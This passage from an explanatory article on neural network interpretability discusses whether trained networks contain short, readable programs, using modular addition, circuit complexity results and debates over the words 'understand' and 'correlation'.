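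Furman acknowledges that the networks researchers have explained completely may be exceptions, and he says that such clean results are very rare. He thinks researchers may be looking at the wrong level. In a 2017 experiment, Eric Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor that ran Atari games. Disabling single transistors revealed little about the games, although the chip was certainly running programs. The warning about levels is fair, but it could be used to excuse any failure to find a program in a network, so it isn't evidence that one is there.

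It is also unclear what it means for a set of weights to contain a particular program. Programs are distinct from one another, while weights can change by any amount, however small. Imagine a network that runs both short programs for addition modulo 113 and blends their answers, with a weight *t* that determines the mixture:

answer = (1 − *t*) × dividing program + *t* × subtracting program.

Inside the original table, the two programs always agree, so the answer is right for every value of *t*. For 200 + 200, which is outside the table, the answer is 61 + 226*t*, so it rises smoothly from 61 to 287 as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The network runs one program at *t* = 0 and the other at *t* = 1, but there is no natural point at which it switches. Furman hopes a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory will help. It studies changes to the weights that don't affect the output, such as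 changes to a unit that is never active. A network with such a unit behaves like a smaller network, which is a first step towards saying where one program ends and another begins.

No one knows how training could find short programs so quickly, either. Even approximations of Solomonoff's method take exponentially long, while gradient descent only makes small local adjustments. The loss function doesn't usually measure program length. In modular addition, weight decay made training favor the simpler solution, but Furman doesn't know how widely this explanation applies.

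Some evidence from trained networks suggests otherwise. The transformer that learned to predict the orbits of planets didn't learn Newton's law, although the law is very short. It may have found another short program that predicted orbits well enough. Language models also seem to do at least some arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb, which together are longer than the school method. Perhaps training finds whichever programs gradient descent can reach easily, only some of which are short.

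### Circuits that nobody can read

Even if trained networks contain programs, people may be unable to read them. One argument for this comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve problems. In that field, a circuit is any arrangement of simple logic gates that turns some bits into others. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a trained network is equivalent to a very large circuit of this kind.

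Researchers have found it very hard to prove things about circuits in general. Shannon showed in 1949 that nearly every yes-or-no function of *n* bits needs at least about 2^*n*/*n* gates, which is more than 50,000 for 20 bits. Yet for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles of any size, nobody has proved that the number of gates must grow faster than in proportion to input size. Small circuits may do surprising things, or people may be bad at reasoning about them. Even checking whether two circuits ever give different answers can take exponentially long with every known method.

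These results concern the worst case, but researchers only need to understand the circuits that training produces. No method can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, but programmers read and correct each other's code every day. Researchers did work out the algorithm used by the networks for modular addition, after much careful work. The argument is a good reason to doubt that one method will explain every possible network, and it suggests researchers should concentrate on particular mechanisms in particular networks.

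Gyges also predicts that as AI systems become more efficient, some may have no explanation shorter than the system itself. This would be true if an explanation had to reproduce every output exactly, because a system with no waste can't be compressed. But most explanations leave things out. A street map, for example, is useful because it omits nearly everything about a city. A short explanation should be judged by how much of the network's behaviour it can still predict, which researchers can measure.

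### Words and facts

Some of this disagreement is about the word "understand". Zakai says that the definition used by Guest and colleagues isn't wrong, but that scientists also use the word in other valid ways. He thinks understanding is a matter of degree, so one can understand a network's purpose and arithmetic and still have much to learn. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson argues that a similar controversy, over networks as models of the brain, is largely about what counts as scientific progress. She adds that nobody can discuss progress without a goal in mind.

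How much someone needs to know about a network also depends on their goal. Guest and colleagues object strongly to scientists who use neural networks in place of human participants in experiments, and Zakai agrees. One can see the problem knowing only that a language model learned to continue text and has none of the experiences that researchers might ask about in a survey. Someone who relies on a network for medical advice needs to know more about how it reaches its answers.

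The word "correlation" is similarly ambiguous. If it covers every regularity that a network learns from examples, then the rule for addition is a correlation too, and no experiment could show that networks go beyond correlations. If it covers only associations between things that occurred together in the training data, the claim that networks learn only correlations is testable, and the network for modular addition is a counterexample.

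The dispute also involves factual questions, such as whether the units, the goal and the data determine the algorithm. In a strict sense they do, if the training procedure and every random number it used are also known, because repeating the training would then give the same weights. But this copies the network without explaining it. If the starting weights or the training method can vary, the evidence is mixed. The networks that drew the same pictures were organised very differently, while those for modular addition seem to share one general procedure and differ in the details. So the task may determine the algorithm in some cases, but only at a coarse level.

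Another factual question is whether knowing the algorithm lets us predict things we couldn't predict otherwise. It did for the small network that closes brackets in Python code, because researchers predicted from its circuit that it would fail on long nested lists. By contrast, McCoy and others used only GPT-4's training objective to predict its errors in counting letters. We can't infer from these cases how often we need the algorithm to predict what the largest models will do, because researchers have traced only a small part of what those models do.
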